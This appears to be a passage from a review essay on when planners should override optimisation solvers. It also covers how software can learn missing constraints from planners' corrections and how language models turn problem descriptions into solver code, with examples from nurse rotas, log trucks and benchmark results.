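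The pattern has continued with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found that people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35, from 171 results). Combinations did better when people and AI handled separate parts of the task, although the comparison doesn't prove that dividing the work was the cause. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, so these figures need more caution than the earlier ones.

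Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the evidence understates how well people and AI can work together because most participants had no chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis included a condition in which people found out the right answers. When participants got both feedback and explanations from the AI, the combination tended to beat the better of the two (g = 0.30, though the range of uncertainty includes zero). When they got explanations without feedback, it tended to do worse than the better of the two (g = −0.31). No study varied feedback at random, so other differences between the studies may explain this.

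A head nurse who has drawn up rotas for ten years has had far more practice than these participants. Whether she has learned from it depends on whether anyone told her how the rotas turned out.

### When there is no right answer

These experiments need a score that everyone accepts. A hotel review is either fake or genuine, and a bird belongs to one species, so answers can be marked right or wrong. The ward has no such agreed score for choosing between 3-3-1 and 3-2-2. The manager's 3-2-2 costs 40 euros more than the solver's rota, but the gap between the nurses is one night smaller. The choice of score determines which rota is better, so it makes little sense to ask whether the manager or the solver is "better alone".

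The car parts experiments did not have this problem because profit was a reasonable measure for a retailer. In Boston, families disagreed about who should start early, so no experiment of this kind could have identified the right timetable.

The laboratory results do apply to the factual parts of a planner's work, such as predicting how busy a night will be. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that it may be worth keeping people involved if they prevent rare, very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. A ward might accept a slightly more expensive rota every week to avoid one night a year with nobody qualified on duty.

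### A good change that spoils the plan

A planner can be right about one part of a schedule and still damage the rest. Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues (2026), who work on timber transport in Canada, note in *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* that planners usually make changes locally and under time pressure, without seeing how those changes affect the whole plan.

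Suppose a solver gives two trucks two loads each, and truck 1 must deliver load A before collecting load C at 8:20. The planner knows that rain has softened a forest road, so load A will take 15 minutes longer than the solver assumed. Truck 1 would then miss the 8:20 pick-up, so she hires a third truck.

| | Truck 1 | Truck 2 | Third truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | A until 8:10, then C at 8:20 | B until 7:55, then D at 8:30 | Not needed |
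| Changed by hand | A until 8:25 | B until 7:55, then D at 8:30 | C at 8:20 |
| Changed and solved again | A until 8:25, then D at 8:30 | B until 7:55, then C at 8:20 | Not needed |

The planner was right about the road, but the third truck was unnecessary. If she had been planning for only two trucks, she might have noticed that they could exchange their second loads, but she probably would not have noticed with fifty.

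An optimised plan is vulnerable to later changes because its parts depend on one another. Boasson describes simulations by Powell and colleagues in which later departures from an optimised schedule undid much of its advantage. A user who expected such departures could do nearly as well, and sometimes better, with a short-sighted schedule. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue*, Grand-Clément and Pauphilet have shown how to compute recommendations that people can depart from without a severe loss in performance.

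### Solving again around the change

The usual remedy is to lock the planner's change in as a constraint and solve the rest again, as interactive tools do. If Ben has a class on Thursday, the ward manager adds one line:

```
B₄ = 0      Ben does not work on the fourth night, Thursday
```

When the planner gave Thursday to Cleo by hand, the rota cost 1,560 euros. The solver gives Thursday to Ana and Wednesday to Ben, which keeps the cost at 1,520. Accommodating Ben's class therefore adds nothing to the ward's costs, and the extra 40 euros came only from the planner's manual change.

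If she wants Cleo to have at least two nights, she adds that rule instead, and the solver returns a rota for 1,560 euros. The 40 euros is now the true cost of that rule, and she can decide whether to pay it.

A planner who overrules the solver should constrain the rota only as much as her reason requires. Suppose she has already promised Cleo the Sunday shift. If she then enters "Cleo works on Thursday", the rota costs 1,560 euros, but if she enters "Ben does not work on Thursday", it still costs 1,520.

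Running the solver again can disturb people who had nothing to do with the original problem. The manual change affects one night, while the solver's version affects two, including Ana's Wednesday. If the manager has already published the rota, the modeller can add a penalty of p euros for each changed night. The manual change then costs 40 + p and the solver's version costs 2p, which is better only if p is below 40. A month before the shifts, p is probably below 40, but on the day it may be higher because Ana may have arranged her week around them.

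This remedy can't correct a mistaken override. If Ben's class ended in June, the solver will keep finding the cheapest rota that works around it, so a fixed change needs an end date or a regular check. Abdellaoui and colleagues distinguish one-off disruptions, such as a closed road, from rules that planners apply repeatedly. Such rules belong in the formulation, and software may be able to learn them from planners' corrections.

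### Trusting a solver too little or too much

A planner can reject a good solution or accept a bad one. The override log contains only the solutions she changed, so an employer who reviews only that log will miss the bad ones she approved.

The *Introduction to the Special Issue* summarises three experiments on predicting demand, in which Balakrishnan and colleagues found that people tend to take a fixed weighted average of their own forecast and the algorithm's, whether or not they have extra information. A shop manager who always splits the difference can therefore make both errors, giving the algorithm's forecast too little weight when they have no extra information and too much when they do.

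| | Algorithm's forecast | Her forecast | Her plan | Actual customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Tuesday | 100 | 120 | 110 | 100 |
| Street festival missing from the data | 100 | 200 | 150 | 200 |

The planner trusts the algorithm too little on an ordinary Tuesday and too much on the day of the festival. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that telling people which inputs the algorithm used helped. If she can see that local events aren't among them, she has a good reason to rely on her own figure on the festival day.

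The same overview cites Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) for the finding that letting people adjust an algorithm can make them more willing to use it. This helps if planners would otherwise ignore the solver, but greater willingness to use it doesn't guarantee better decisions.

Letting people overrule an automated system does more harm in some settings than in others. Bianchi and Brière studied investors who could accept or refuse an automated adviser's suggestions, and found that giving them the final say led to only slightly worse results than full automation. In hotel pricing, Garcia and colleagues found that managers had useful private information but lost revenue because they changed prices too seldom. Keeping the old price took almost no effort, but it can also be a way of overruling the software. Handing all pricing to the software would have worked substantially better.

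In some methods, people supply only what they know. Flicker's method takes a manager's forecast, corrects it for common biases and calculates the order from it. In eight experiments, it consistently did better than both the managers' own orders and the algorithm alone.

People can also learn to spot the cases where an algorithm is likely to be wrong. In a field experiment on loan applications, Wang and colleagues found that evaluators working with an algorithm did better than evaluators alone or the algorithm alone, in all four versions tested. The evaluators added most when they treated inconsistencies in the algorithm's output as a sign to override it.

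### Tests for an override

The manager should first try to name something that the formulation lacks, which she can do only if she can see its constraints and data in readable form. A specific reason such as "Ben has a class" is easier to check than "This rota looks wrong", but experienced planners often notice a problem before they can explain it. A modeller can accept an unexplained change for one week and look for the reason afterwards.

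The log should record the planner's reason as well as the change. "Not sure" should be a permitted answer, because otherwise people will invent reasons to fill the box.

If the manager's reason is a priority, she can use the solver to calculate what it costs. If she drops the request on learning that it costs 40 euros, she had misjudged the cost. If she still wants it, she should check whether the decision is hers to make, because Ben loses 220 euros in pay when Cleo gets his night. Her preference deserves less weight if she would apply it only when it favours Cleo than if she would apply it to any of the three.

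Employers can direct people's attention to cases where staff are likely to have information that the data lacks, such as new products or unusual weeks. *Against Your Better Judgment?*, based on a survey of 149 forecasters and four case studies, concludes that many organisations would forecast more accurately if they limited manual adjustments to forecasts. The car parts results suggest limiting adjustments by product type, since a general ban would also have lost the merchants' gains on new parts.

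Where the goal is agreed and mistakes do little harm, an employer can copy Kesavan and Kushwaha's design and ignore a random tenth of the overrides to see what happens. This would be unacceptable for a safety concern or for Ben's class. On the ward, a trial of more even rotas could measure what they cost and whether fewer nurses resign, but the manager would still have to decide how much a more even rota is worth.

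## Learning missing constraints from planners' corrections

A ward that logs its manager's overrides soon has a file pairing each rota the solver proposed with the one that went out. If the solver gives Ana seven nights every week and the manager always cuts her to three, software might infer the missing rule from the file, so the manager wouldn't have to state it or answer hundreds of questions about made-up rotas. This is difficult because a correction shows what the manager changed but not why.

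### Optimisation in reverse

Inverse optimisation reverses a solver's usual task. It starts with a solution that somebody chose, assumes it was the best one by that person's standards, and searches for an objective or constraints that would make it optimal.

```
ordinary problem    given c and the constraints, find the x that minimises cᵀx
inverse problem     given x, find a c, or constraints, for which x is optimal
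```

Suppose the ward's formulation has no cap on nights, but has a penalty of w euros for each extra night the busiest nurse works compared with the least busy. Nobody knows w, but if the manager always sends out a 3-3-1 rota at the usual rates, w must be between 30 and 40. Rotas from weeks with different rates could narrow the range.

That answer depends on looking for a penalty. A three-night cap with no penalty would also make 3-3-1 optimal. An objective of zero would too, but it makes every rota optimal, so a useful method needs a way to reject such empty explanations.

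*Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey of the field, describes how Wei and Vaze used crew schedules from an American regional airline to calibrate a crew-scheduling model. You et al. used GPS data to model the routes of trucking companies, which helps city planners predict how trucks will respond to new parking or delivery rules. The trucking model only has to predict the companies' choices, even unwise ones. But a ward's solver produces next week's rota, so it matters whether the rotas it learns from were good.

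### Two motors and two machines

Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *TACIT*, show with a small example how little a single correction reveals. A manufacturer chooses how many motors (x) to produce and how many machines (y) to assemble:

```
maximise    2x + 5y
subject to  2x + 3y ≤ 10      production capacity
            x + y ≤ 4         handling
            x, y are whole numbers, 0 or more
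```

The solver returns (0, 3), meaning no motors and three machines, with a value of 15. Every machine needs a motor, but the formulation omits this constraint. The user corrects the plan to (2, 2), which is worth 14 and is the best plan when the number of motors, x, must be at least the number of machines, y.

Other repairs explain the correction equally well. The table adds a busier month, in which the two limits rise to 15 and 6, to show where the repairs differ.

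| Repair | Original month | Busier month |
|---|---|---|
| At least as many motors as machines | 2 motors, 2 machines | 3 motors, 3 machines |
| At most two machines | 2 motors, 2 machines | 4 motors, 2 machines |
| At least one motor | 2 motors, 2 machines | 1 motor, 4 machines |
| A motor is worth 3 instead of 2 | 2 motors, 2 machines | No motors, 5 machines |

If the user corrects the busier month to (3, 3), only the first repair in the table fits both months. Ten more corrections from months like the original would have eliminated none of the repairs, so variety in the data matters more than quantity. Even two different months don't rule out every other constraint. For example, "at least two motors" also gives (2, 2) and then (3, 3). It fails only in a still busier month, such as one with limits of 20 and 8, where it would let the solver assemble five machines from two motors.

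Someone who knows what a motor is would pick the right rule after one correction. The numbers alone don't contain that knowledge, and the methods below differ mainly in what they use instead.

### Predicting what the planner will change

One approach doesn't look for the rule at all. Hewitt and Frejinger (2020), in *Data-driven optimization model customization*, had software vendors in mind, who would like to sell one planning product to many customers with different house rules. Bayani, Adulyasak and Rousseau (2024), in *Learning and modeling implicit constraints in optimization models through decision trees*, set out the method in three steps:

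1. Write the general problem that all customers share.
2. Collect past pairs of solver's solution and executed plan, and fit an equation that predicts the planner's version of each variable from the solver's.
3. Put these equations into the formulation, with a penalty for every difference between a solution and its predicted correction.

In symbols, the solver then faces this problem:

```
maximise    r·x − c(δ₁ + … + δₙ)
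subject to  the original constraints
            yᵢ = β̂ᵢ + βᵢ₁x₁ + … + βᵢₙxₙ       predicted correction of variable i
            δᵢ ≥ yᵢ − xᵢ,   δᵢ ≥ xᵢ − yᵢ       size of the predicted change
```

The solver therefore looks for a profitable plan that the planner would probably leave unchanged. The penalty c determines how much profit it gives up to find one.

Hewitt and Frejinger used linear regression for the equations and reported that, in tests on synthetic data, the solutions were regularly of high quality. Bayani and colleagues added decision trees, which can express if-then rules. They simulated hidden rules for a packing problem and for nurse rosters. The trees generally did better than regression, mainly when some decisions were yes-or-no choices.

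On the ward, this method can miss even a simple rule. Suppose the three rates of 200, 220 and 260 euros pass from nurse to nurse, with every order equally common. The solver always gives the cheapest nurse all seven nights. The manager enforces a three-night cap, so the cheapest nurse works three nights, the next cheapest three and the dearest one. In weekly totals, a nurse with seven proposed nights ends up with three, and a nurse with none ends up with two on average. The regression line is

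```
predicted nights = 2 + (proposed nights) / 7
```

In a week when Ana is the cheapest and Cleo the dearest, the solver gives these results:

| Penalty for each night of predicted change | Nights for Ana, Ben and Cleo | Cost in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 12 euros | 7-0-0 | 1,400 |
| From 12 to 35 euros | 5-2-0 | 1,440 |
| Above 35 euros | 3-2-2 | 1,560 |

No penalty singles out 3-3-1, the 1,520-euro rota that the manager would send out. A small penalty leaves the cap broken, while a large one moves everybody towards the average, which obeys the cap but costs 40 euros too much.

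Bouscary and colleagues found the same pattern in their tests of the regression method. Raising the penalty from 1 to 256 increased the share of solutions that obeyed all the hidden rules from 51 to 62 per cent, but the share that were also within 1 per cent of the true optimum fell from 13 to 1 per cent.

They also prove that a strict version of the method, in which the solver may return only plans that the predictor would leave unchanged, can't repair every omission. Their proof uses a shift that can start an hour early (x = −1), on time (x = 0) or an hour late (x = 1). The formulation minimises dx, but omits a penalty of 1 for any change from the usual time. With the penalty included, the right answer is x = 1 when d = −2, x = 0 when d = 0, and x = −1 when d = 2. A learned restriction has to permit both −1 and 1 so that the solver can return the first and last of these answers. But when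 d = 0, the formulation scores all permitted times equally, so nothing favours starting on time. Somebody has to add the missing penalty to the objective.

### Log trucks in Canada

Abdellaoui and colleagues applied the prediction method to a real timber network with more than 900 forest blocks, 50 mills and about 110 trucks. They took 192 weekly problems from 48 months of operations. They trained three predictors on 150 of these weeks and kept 20 later weeks for the final test.

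The predictors were a linear regression, a decision tree and a graph neural network, which passes information between connected items, in this case trips that share a place. Each estimated, from 0 to 1, how likely a trip was to appear in the executed plan. The study's main addition is a rule for combining them. For each trip, the solver used the prediction furthest from 0.5, on the grounds that a prediction of 0.97 is more certain than one of 0.6.

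The company's planners adjusted plans continuously and did not always log their changes, so the records mixed lasting rules with reactions to closed roads and broken trucks. The researchers therefore simulated the corrections. They took five kinds of rule that the planners said they applied most often, added them to the formulation, and solved it again, keeping the new plan close to the original. The planners reviewed the results and confirmed they were realistic.

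Every method's plans followed every rule in all the test weeks, but Abdellaoui and colleagues point out that this follows from how the methods work. With a large enough penalty, any predictor better than chance keeps the solver from breaking a rule. The informative figure is how much more the plan costs than one from a solver given the rule.

| Hidden rule | Regression | Tree | Graph network | All three combined |
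|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain trucks may not visit a certain block | 0.63% | 0.68% | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| One home base may not send trucks to certain blocks | 0.61% | 0.54% | 0.54% | 0.15% |
| A group of trucks may not visit two groups of blocks on one day | 3.39% | 4.11% | 3.39% | 1.33% |
| Certain mills take no deliveries after a certain time | 0.41% | 0.41% | 0.08% | 0.07% |
| Only one of two groups of mills takes morning deliveries | 0.43% | 0.77% | 0.04% | 0.04% |
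| All five rules | 2.44% | 1.82% | 2.34% | 1.64% |

Combining the predictors helped most with the third rule, where it cut the extra cost by more than half. With all five rules, the combination beat the decision tree by only 0.18 percentage points, which is weak evidence from 20 weeks. Average solving time rose from about 10 minutes to 17, which is still practical for daily planning.

The planners had been spending one to two hours a day on adjustments. The study can't show how much of that time the software would save, because the planners had not yet used it in their daily work, although a pilot was in preparation. It also doesn't test whether the software can distinguish a rule from a reaction to a closed road, since the simulated corrections contained no such reactions.

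### From corrections to written rules

Bouscary and colleagues' system, TACIT, tries to repair the formulation itself. It combines a solver, which can test a constraint against the data, with a language model, which can use the names and meanings of the variables. TACIT first deletes any constraint that an accepted solution breaks, then searches for missing constraints in two ways.

In one direction, the solver works from the data. It looks for a cut, an inequality that every corrected solution satisfies and at least one of the solver's rejected solutions breaks. It prefers cuts with few terms, because these are easier to read and less likely to fit a coincidence. The language model then tidies the numbers. For example, it can turn

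```
0.98xᵢ + 1.03xⱼ − 1.01yₖ ≤ 0.97      into      xᵢ + xⱼ − yₖ ≤ 1
```

The language model also proposes broader versions of the solver's cuts. In one test, the hidden rule was that employees 3 and 5 never work on the same day. The solver's cut covered only day 7, and a formulation repaired with such raw cuts never gave the right answer on new weeks. The language model extended the cut to every day, which was the hidden rule.

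In the other direction, the language model proposes a template, a type of rule with its numbers left blank, and the solver fills in the numbers. One hidden rule was that a company ships its goods in fixed-size batches. The language model proposed a new variable for the number of batches and an unknown batch size L, and the solver found that L was 2. A cut could not have expressed this rule, because the original formulation had no variable that counted batches.

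TACIT also adjusts the objective. It keeps a proposed repair only if the new formulation explains more of the corrections. A formulation explains a correction if it makes the user's solution optimal or nearly optimal and the rejected one worse. TACIT stops after five rounds, or earlier if it has explained every correction.

For the manufacturer, the solver could find both "at most two machines" and "at least as many motors as machines" from the single correction. A language model can favour the second because it has learned from ordinary text that machines contain motors. Such text doesn't help with a rule like Ben's Thursday class, which the model can infer only from the pattern of corrections.

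### How often TACIT finds the rule

Bouscary and colleagues tested TACIT on 38 scenarios covering nine kinds of optimisation problem. In each, they wrote a correct target formulation and a faulty one, which might lack a rule, contain one too many or have a wrong number in the objective. TACIT received 128 examples, each pairing the faulty formulation's solution with the corrected one, though up to half of those solutions were already right. The researchers counted a scenario as recovered if the repaired formulation gave a feasible solution within 1 per cent of the optimum on all 256 new examples.

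They ran every method five times on each scenario and reported two measures, which are easy to confuse.

| Method | Average recovery over all runs | Scenarios recovered in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|
| TACIT with GPT-5.6-sol | 64.2% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol alone | 46.8% | 60.5% |
| TACIT with Kimi-K2.6 | 55.3% | 71.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 alone | 30.0% | 36.8% |
| TACIT with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45.3% | 63.2% |
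| DeepSeek-V4-Flash alone | 19.5% | 31.6% |
| Penalties based on regression or trees | 0% | 0% |

With the best language model, TACIT recovered 30 of the 38 scenarios at least once in five runs, but only about 122 of the 190 runs succeeded. A company that runs the system once should therefore expect a success rate of about 64 per cent, and running it five times can bring that closer to 79 per cent only if the company can tell which run worked. It can get some idea by checking whether a run explains every correction it was given, since 66.3 per cent of runs did so, close to the share that succeeded on new examples.

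The methods that scored zero in the last row often came within 1 per cent of the best cost in the log-transport study, but the two tests were very different. Most of the timber rules banned particular trips at particular times, which a predictor can learn trip by trip, and the study reported average costs. Bouscary and colleagues included faulty objectives and missing variables, and counted a single failure among 256 examples against a method. Their result shows that predicting corrections seldom recovers a general rule, but a company with simple bans to learn might still do well with it.

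The solver and the language model both contributed. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, average recovery was 14.7 per cent with the solver's raw cuts and 21.1 per cent when the language model wrote templates and guessed the numbers. When the solver filled in the numbers instead, recovery rose to 41.1 per cent, and the full system reached 45.3 per cent. Recovery improved surprisingly little with more data, from 36.3 per cent with 32 examples to 43.2 per cent with 256.

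The corrections came from the target formulations, not from planners at work, so each was the best possible answer under one fixed set of rules. A real planner gets tired, reacts to bad weather, and may settle for the first rota that looks acceptable. When the researchers made the corrected solutions up to 5 per cent worse than the optimum, average recovery with DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell from 45.3 to 40.5 per cent. But these solutions still obeyed every true rule, so the test doesn't cover a planner who sometimes breaks one.

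On the ward, one such exception could be enough to remove a valid constraint. Suppose the formulation already contains the three-night cap, and the manager once gave Ana a fourth night because Ben was ill. TACIT's first step would delete the cap, since an accepted rota breaks it. The solver couldn't recover the cap as a cut, because a cut must hold for every accepted rota. The language model is given the deleted constraints and might propose a version of the cap with an exception, but only if the data record that Ben was ill.

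### Watching experts at work

Other methods learn from experts' whole schedules, without a solver's proposal to compare them with. For *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018) worked with a labour ward in a Boston hospital, where a "resource nurse" assigns each patient a room and a nurse.

Their software treats each decision as a set of comparisons. If the nurse gives a room to patient A while B and C are waiting, the software records that she chose A over B and A over C. It records no preference between B and C, because she didn't choose between them. Each comparison lists how the two options differ, for example in waiting time or deadline, and a classifier learns which differences led the expert to prefer one to the other. For a new decision, the classifier compares every pair of options, and the option that does best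 overall ranks highest. A second classifier then predicts whether the expert would act now or wait.

The method needs few examples. After 15 demonstrations of an artificial scheduling problem, it chose the correct next step up to 95 per cent of the time, and it still learned well from a simulated expert who was wrong up to 20 per cent of the time. In the hospital, nurses and doctors accepted 90 per cent of its high-quality recommendations. The method relies on experts to name the factors that matter, which earlier research suggests they do well. The same research found that experts struggle to explain how they weigh those factors, so the software learns the weighting from their choices.

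Gombolay and colleagues also combined this method with an exact solver to choose decoys that protect a ship from missiles. The software imitates the experts to produce a first schedule, which the solver uses as a starting point for branch and bound. This was up to 9.5 times faster than optimisation alone, and the solutions were substantially better than the experts' own. The experts influence only where the search begins, so their bad habits may slow the solver, but the objective still determines the answer.

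Amazon's 2021 routing challenge treated demonstrations as the standard to match, which is the more demanding way to use them. Delivery drivers often leave the planned sequence of stops because they know where they can park or which streets are slow in the morning. Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave research teams several thousand past routes and asked them to predict the order in which experienced drivers would visit the stops on new routes. The winners, William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun, noticed that drivers tend to finish one small zone before starting the next and visit the zones in regular patterns. They built these patterns into a route-planning program as constraints.

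The contest scored teams by how closely their routes matched the drivers' own, so a team that found a better route than the driver's would have lost points. Amazon reduced this problem by rating the quality of its past routes and scoring the teams against good ones. The results therefore depend on Amazon's idea of a good route, which may differ from the driver's.

### Rules that nobody chose

All these methods assume that past decisions are worth imitating, at least on average, which isn't always true. The car parts merchants' overrides reduced profit overall, so software trained on them would have learned to keep old parts that the retailer was better off dropping. Random mistakes may cancel out, but these methods would learn consistent ones as rules.

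According to Gombolay and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues try to allow for poor examples by estimating how trustworthy each demonstrator is and inferring what that person intended to achieve. This assumes that the software can measure trustworthiness accurately. On the ward, someone would first have to decide what makes one manager's rotas better than another's.

Experts also disagree with one another. Sammut and colleagues trained an autopilot on demonstrations by human pilots and learned a separate model for each pilot because the pilots flew the same plan differently. If one ward manager prefers 3-3-1 and her deputy prefers 3-2-2, software trained on both their rotas may learn a compromise that neither would defend. Separate models avoid this, but the rota then depends on which of them is on duty.

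People can keep following a rule after the reason for it has gone, and software that learns the rule makes this more likely. Once the software has learned to keep Ben off Thursdays, the manager has nothing to correct, so the log won't show when his class has ended. Abdellaoui and colleagues plan to retrain their predictors every week on recent plans to keep up with changing practice. This works for new rules, because they produce corrections, but an old rule disappears from the data only if somebody remembers to break it. When a planner accepts a bad plan because she is busy, her acceptance also becomes evidence for that plan.

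The most serious case is a consistent pattern that was wrong from the start. Suppose Saturday nights carry extra pay. Whenever the solver gives Cleo a Saturday, the manager swaps it with one of Ben's nights, because she assumes that a mother of young children wouldn't want to work at the weekend. Nobody has asked Cleo. After 30 weeks the corrections are perfectly consistent, and the simplest rule that explains them is

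```
C₆ = 0      Cleo does not work on the sixth night, Saturday
```

This repair is successful by every measure in these studies. It fits the data, predicts the manager's next correction, and would save her a minute a week. It would also turn the manager's assumption into a hard constraint that costs Cleo money every time her turn comes. Removing the nurses' names from the data might not help, because the software could learn a substitute, such as a rule about everyone who uses the hospital nursery.

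Boston's old school timetable raises the same problem on a larger scale. An inverse method that assumed this timetable was optimal would have inferred a preference for late elementary school starts in richer neighbourhoods. But the pattern resulted more from the city's failure to rotate start times as promised than from anyone's considered view.

A rule inferred from decisions is at best a good description of what people did. It becomes a ward rule only when someone with the authority to set such rules accepts it, preferably after hearing from the people it affects.

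### Approving a repair

A strong reason to prefer readable repairs is that nobody can approve a rule without knowing what it is. In the regression method, each of the ward's 21 variables has its own equation, with 21 coefficients and a constant. Cleo's exclusion from Saturdays could be spread over many of the resulting 462 numbers. Hewitt and Frejinger remove coefficients that aren't statistically significant, and Bayani and colleagues use methods that favour simpler equations, but the result still describes how a planner edits rotas. The line C₆ = 0 is much easier to question, because the manager can read it, remember why she makes the swap, and ask Cleo whether she minds.

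TACIT's repairs are explicit, though not always clear. In one scenario the target was to maximise the total demand fulfilled, and the system returned this objective, where zᵢ is 1 if request i is fulfilled, sᵢ is its size and the xᵢⱼ are the amounts supplied to it:

```
minimise   −1.90 Σ sᵢzᵢ − 0.10 Σ zᵢ − 2.42 Σ xᵢⱼ
```

The amounts supplied to a request always add up to sᵢzᵢ, so the first and last terms combine into −4.32 Σ sᵢzᵢ. The middle term only adds a slight preference for fulfilling more requests. A modeller can work this out, but most planners would need an explanation in words.

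A clearly worded rule can also be too persuasive. Extending a cut from one day to all days, as the language model does, assumes that the reason for it applies generally. This was true for employees 3 and 5 because the researchers had written the rule that way. In a real workplace, the reason might be temporary, such as a shared car being in the garage that week. The manager therefore needs to see which corrections support a proposed rule and how far it goes beyond them. For example, the rule could be presented as "Employees 3 and 5 never work together, based on one Sunday in March", so that the manager can question whether one Sunday is enough evidence.

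Bouscary and colleagues list the absence of a human in the loop as an advantage, since TACIT needs no answers from users while it searches. Saving people's time during the search seems sensible, provided they make the decision afterwards. The five-step framework for optimisation with learned constraints in Fajemisin, Maragno and den Hertog (2024) likewise ends with validating and improving the model. Some of the modellers interviewed by Lawless and colleagues worried that automation might obscure critical judgement, and putting a repair into use without review would do so.

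For the ward, a review could start by solving several past weeks with and without the proposed rule, to show the manager how it changes the rota's cost and who gains or loses nights. If several rules explain the same corrections, the software could find a week in which they produce different rotas, like the busier month in the motors and machines example, and ask her which rota she would send out. As with overrides, an approved rule should be recorded with its reason and a review date. The Saturday rule would probably fail this review, because the manager would have to write down a reason for a rule that doesn't change the rota's cost but changes Cleo's pay by a Saturday premium every time.

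## Language models that write the formulation

Software can learn a ward's rules from corrections only after somebody has corrected rotas for months. A manager without those corrections can instead describe her problem to a language model, which can write the formulation. She no longer has to find a modeller, but a modeller would have asked about what she forgot to mention.

### From a description to a rota

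Suppose she types in the nurses' rates, says that the ward needs one nurse a night and that nobody works more than three nights, and asks for the cheapest rota. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OPT-Engine*, describe the two translations that follow. The language model first turns the description into a formulation, then turns the formulation into code for a solver. In Python, the limit on nights becomes

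```
for n in nurses:
    model.addConstr(sum(x[n, t] for t in nights) <= 3)
```

The solver runs the code and returns a rota. If the code crashes, many systems send the error message back to the language model, which rewrites the code and tries again.

The manager could also skip the solver and ask the language model for a rota directly, but this works badly on larger problems. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches using the language model DeepSeek-V3.2. At the hardest level of one problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, the model got 2 per cent of the answers right by reasoning in words and 80 per cent by writing code for a solver. It got 44 per cent when it could write ordinary Python calculations but not call a solver.

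The model's written reasoning shows why it failed. It listed all three possible round trips for four cities, but for eight cities, which have 2,520, it used shortcuts such as always going to the nearest unvisited city.

### Three ways to lose a rule

A requirement can be missing from the code because the manager never mentioned it or because the language model left it out. The model can also encode a requirement wrongly. For example, it might read "nobody works more than three nights" as a limit on nights in a row, which would allow Ana to work three nights, take one off and work three more.

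| What happened to the three-night limit | Nights for Ana, Ben and Cleo | Cost in euros |
|---|---|---|
| The manager never mentioned it | 7-0-0 | 1,400 |
| She mentioned it, but the code leaves it out | 7-0-0 | 1,400 |
| The code limits nights in a row | 6-1-0 | 1,420 |
| The code limits total nights, as she meant | 3-3-1 | 1,520 |

The solver reports an optimal solution in all four cases, so a system that repairs code only when it crashes will leave the first three formulations unchanged.

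*SAC-Opt* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of code that sets a lower bound where the description specified an upper one. On the ward, the solver would happen to expose this mistake. Three nurses working at least three nights each need nine nights, but the week has only seven, so the problem would be infeasible. In a problem with looser constraints, the code would run and return a wrong answer.

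Comparing the code with the description can reveal the second and third kinds of failure, but not the first, because the rule is in neither the code nor the description.

### What happens when somebody adds a constraint

Much of the research on automated formulation grew out of NL4Opt, a 2022 competition built on elementary word problems. Later collections of problems are harder. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-5.1, working with a solver, got 65 per cent of the problems right in IndustryOR and 35.5 per cent in OptMATH.

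Such scores don't show which part of the work goes wrong. OPT-Engine therefore generates its own problems, of ten standard types and any size, so that the researchers can change one thing at a time. They made three kinds of change:

- They rewrote the description in more technical language.
- They added a constant to the objective, such as a fixed detour of 10 kilometres whatever the route.
- They added one or two simple constraints.

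One of their problems asks which items a hiker should pack to get the most value within a weight limit C. The added rules were that the hiker must take exactly one of items 1 and 2, and that taking item 3 reduces the capacity by 2 kilograms. If xᵢ is 1 when the hiker packs item i and wᵢ is its weight, the rules take two lines:

```
x₁ + x₂ = 1
w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≤ C − 2x₃
```

These rules add no variables and don't make the problem bigger for the solver. The technical wording and the constant had little effect on accuracy, but the added constraints reduced it substantially, with or without a solver. Chen and colleagues found this drop with both DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.1, and show it in charts without giving an overall figure. They traced failures to mistakes such as omitted constraints.

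Language models may reproduce textbook versions of optimisation problems, which are common in their training data, instead of working through the constraints they are given. If so, they are most likely to get wrong the rules that distinguish one hospital ward from another, which are also the rules a manager is most likely to mention.

The experiment is weaker evidence that objectives are safe, because it changed the objective only by adding a constant. That is easier than making a weight limit depend on what the hiker packs, and it never changes which solution is best. A fairer comparison would also have changed the goal, for instance by adding a penalty for uneven work.

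### Checking each rule separately

OPT-Engine marks an answer as correct if its objective value is within 0.1 per cent of the true optimum, which can let a bad formulation pass. Refai and Ahmed (2025), in *Peering Inside the Black Box*, asked a language model to formulate a problem about assigning aircraft. The model's formulation omitted two of the four true constraints, the capacity limits and the requirement that certain variables be 0 or 1, and included a rule that was not in the reference formulation. The solution still had exactly the right objective value, because the missing constraints made no difference with those data.

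The same could happen on the ward if overtime pay were high enough to keep the cheapest schedule within the three-night limit. Comparing only costs would then not reveal that the limit was missing.

Refai and Ahmed therefore score the constraints directly, using recall and precision. Recall is the share of the true constraints that the model found, here two out of four. Precision is the share of the model's constraints that were true, here two out of three. They tested GPT-5 and two other models and found that recall mattered more than precision for getting good solutions.

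*ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) also checks each constraint separately, but it tests whether models can find the solution to a fully described problem without a solver. Its 200 tasks cover ten fields, including shift scheduling and vehicle routing. A separate program checks the constraints and recalculates the objective, ignoring the value in the model's answer.

| Model | Solutions that satisfy every constraint | Solutions that are also within 0.1% of the optimum |
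|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-pro | 65.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.5% | 12.5% |
| o4-mini | 50.5% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44.5% | 8.5% |

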